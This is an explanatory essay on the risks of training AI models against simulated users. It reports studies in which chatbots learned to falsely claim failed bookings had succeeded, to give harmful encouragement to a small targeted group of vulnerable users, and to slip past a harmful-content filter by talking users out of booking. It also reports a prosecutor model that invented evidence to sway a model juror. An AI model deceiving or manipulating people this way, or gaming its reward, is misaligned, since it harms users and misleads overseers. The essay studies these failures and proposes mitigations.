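Suppose training rewards an assistant for persuading simulated users, and the assistant can choose among 1,000 messages that would each move real people by 3 points. The simulator's predictions are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a typical prediction is off by 1.6. The largest of 1,000 random errors is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest predicted effect will be about 9.5 points. Training selects that message because the simulator overestimates its effect, even though it is no more persuasive than the others.

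If the messages' true effects differ, part of the gain is real. When the true effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest predicted effect is about 12 points, and that message's true effect is between 7 and 8. Training has selected a more persuasive message, but the simulator's estimate of its effect is much less accurate than its estimates for ordinary messages.

#### Training on simulated approval

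Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of chatbots learning to manipulate users. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, and the chatbot learned to provide it. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

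They then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while treating the rest appropriately. A validation study could easily miss a simulator's errors about such a small group. If a simulator is wrong by 50 points about 2% of people and exactly right about everyone else, its mean absolute error is only 1 point.

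The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models.

Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerable users into the experiment, so it doesn't show how many real people would reward such behavior. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority would. The experiment does show that training can lead a model to target a rare type of user, whether that type exists or is a simulator error, even when those users' reactions hardly affect the average.

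#### Later tests with people and other simulators

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains from training against a simulator carry over to people. They trained one assistant with a language model that role-played users and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. They asked 283 people to work with pairs of assistants on writing tasks and choose the better response at each turn. The scores in the first two rows are judge models' ratings from 0 to 100.

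| Measure | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Win rate against the untrained assistant, judged by people | | 51% | 58% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points with that simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant no more often than chance would predict. It still gained 12 points with the other simulator, so that test only partly revealed that the improvement did not carry over to people. The human study measured preferences on writing tasks, not influence, so these numbers may not apply to manipulation. The result is still a reason not to replace a human retest with a second simulator.

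The same problem has appeared with agents that use software tools, where *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls it user-simulator hacking. When an agent was trained with a simulator whose replies hardly varied, its training score stayed high while its performance elsewhere fell. More varied replies prevented the decline.

A model penalised for manipulation still has an incentive to find errors in the simulator. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in cases from historical London court records, with another language model as the juror. The reward was the increase in the juror's belief that the accused was guilty. When the juror was initially sceptical, training raised the number of pieces of evidence the prosecutor invented from about one per case to more than six. Penalising 11 strategies, such as false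 information and threats, reduced their use by about 55%, but it also left the prosecutor less persuasive than training without the penalty did.

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and judged which strategies the prosecutor had used, so some of the reduction could reflect tactics that the model failed to recognize. Wei and colleagues penalized strategies rather than their predicted influence, and they tested no human jurors. Their results therefore don't show how well an influence penalty based on a user simulator would protect people.

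#### Retesting during training

A developer should retest the simulator on the messages that training produces. After each stage of training, she could sample the assistant's new messages, including those with the highest rewards and the lowest predicted influence, and measure their effects on people in a randomized experiment. If the simulator's errors have grown, she should collect more human data, correct the simulator and resume training from an earlier version of the assistant. Repeating a test on a fixed set of ordinary messages would not reveal this growth in error.

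Some technical measures can slow the decline between tests. Suh and colleagues suggest simulators that report their own uncertainty, repeated retraining of the simulator, and short simulations that start from real conversations. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) proposes giving the simulator a description of the new assistant's style, because simulated users become distorted and less varied when the assistant is unlike those in the simulator's training data. The developer should also avoid using the training simulator to compare the trained assistant with its competitors, since that assistant has practiced getting favorable responses from it.

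Optimization can spoil the simulator itself in a similar way. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* trains simulators to produce replies that a judge model can't distinguish from human ones, and warns that a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness in their own metrics. Their simulated users talked for longer than real users, so cutting conversations short brought some scores closer to human scores, even though the simulated users then stopped too early.

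### Accurate simulators as tools for manipulation

A simulator that predicts which people will give in to pressure is also useful to a shop, or anyone else, that wants to exploit them. Better validation makes the simulator more effective for this purpose by showing which predictions are reliable.

Even crude simulators can help a persuader. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to play 20 customers and trained small models to write product descriptions that these customers preferred. They then showed people pairs of descriptions written by one of the models before and after training. People said the post-training description would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). A judge model found misrepresentation in 2.60% of the trained model's descriptions, a small increase from 2.28%. The experiment did not target individuals, but it shows that training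 on simulated customers can make messages more persuasive to real ones. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), similar training made a model with only 3 billion parameters more persuasive to a simulated listener, though still less persuasive than the leading models.

A persuader can benefit from a simulator that is right slightly more often than chance, because failed attempts do the persuader little harm, but a regulator who accuses a shop needs far greater accuracy. Keeping simulators inaccurate would therefore hamper audits more than it would hamper manipulation. However, accurate predictions about individuals let a shop choose the most susceptible people, a danger that El and Zou's simple simulated customers did not pose.

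The main practical protection is to control access. An auditor could keep the simulator and the personal records on her own system, accept a fixed list of messages from a company, and return only group results. She could also limit the number of submissions, because a company that can test thousands of messages can search for the most manipulative one using group results alone. These limits would make independent checks harder, so outside researchers would need supervised access to the individual predictions. The limits also would not stop a company with enough data of its own from building a similar simulator.
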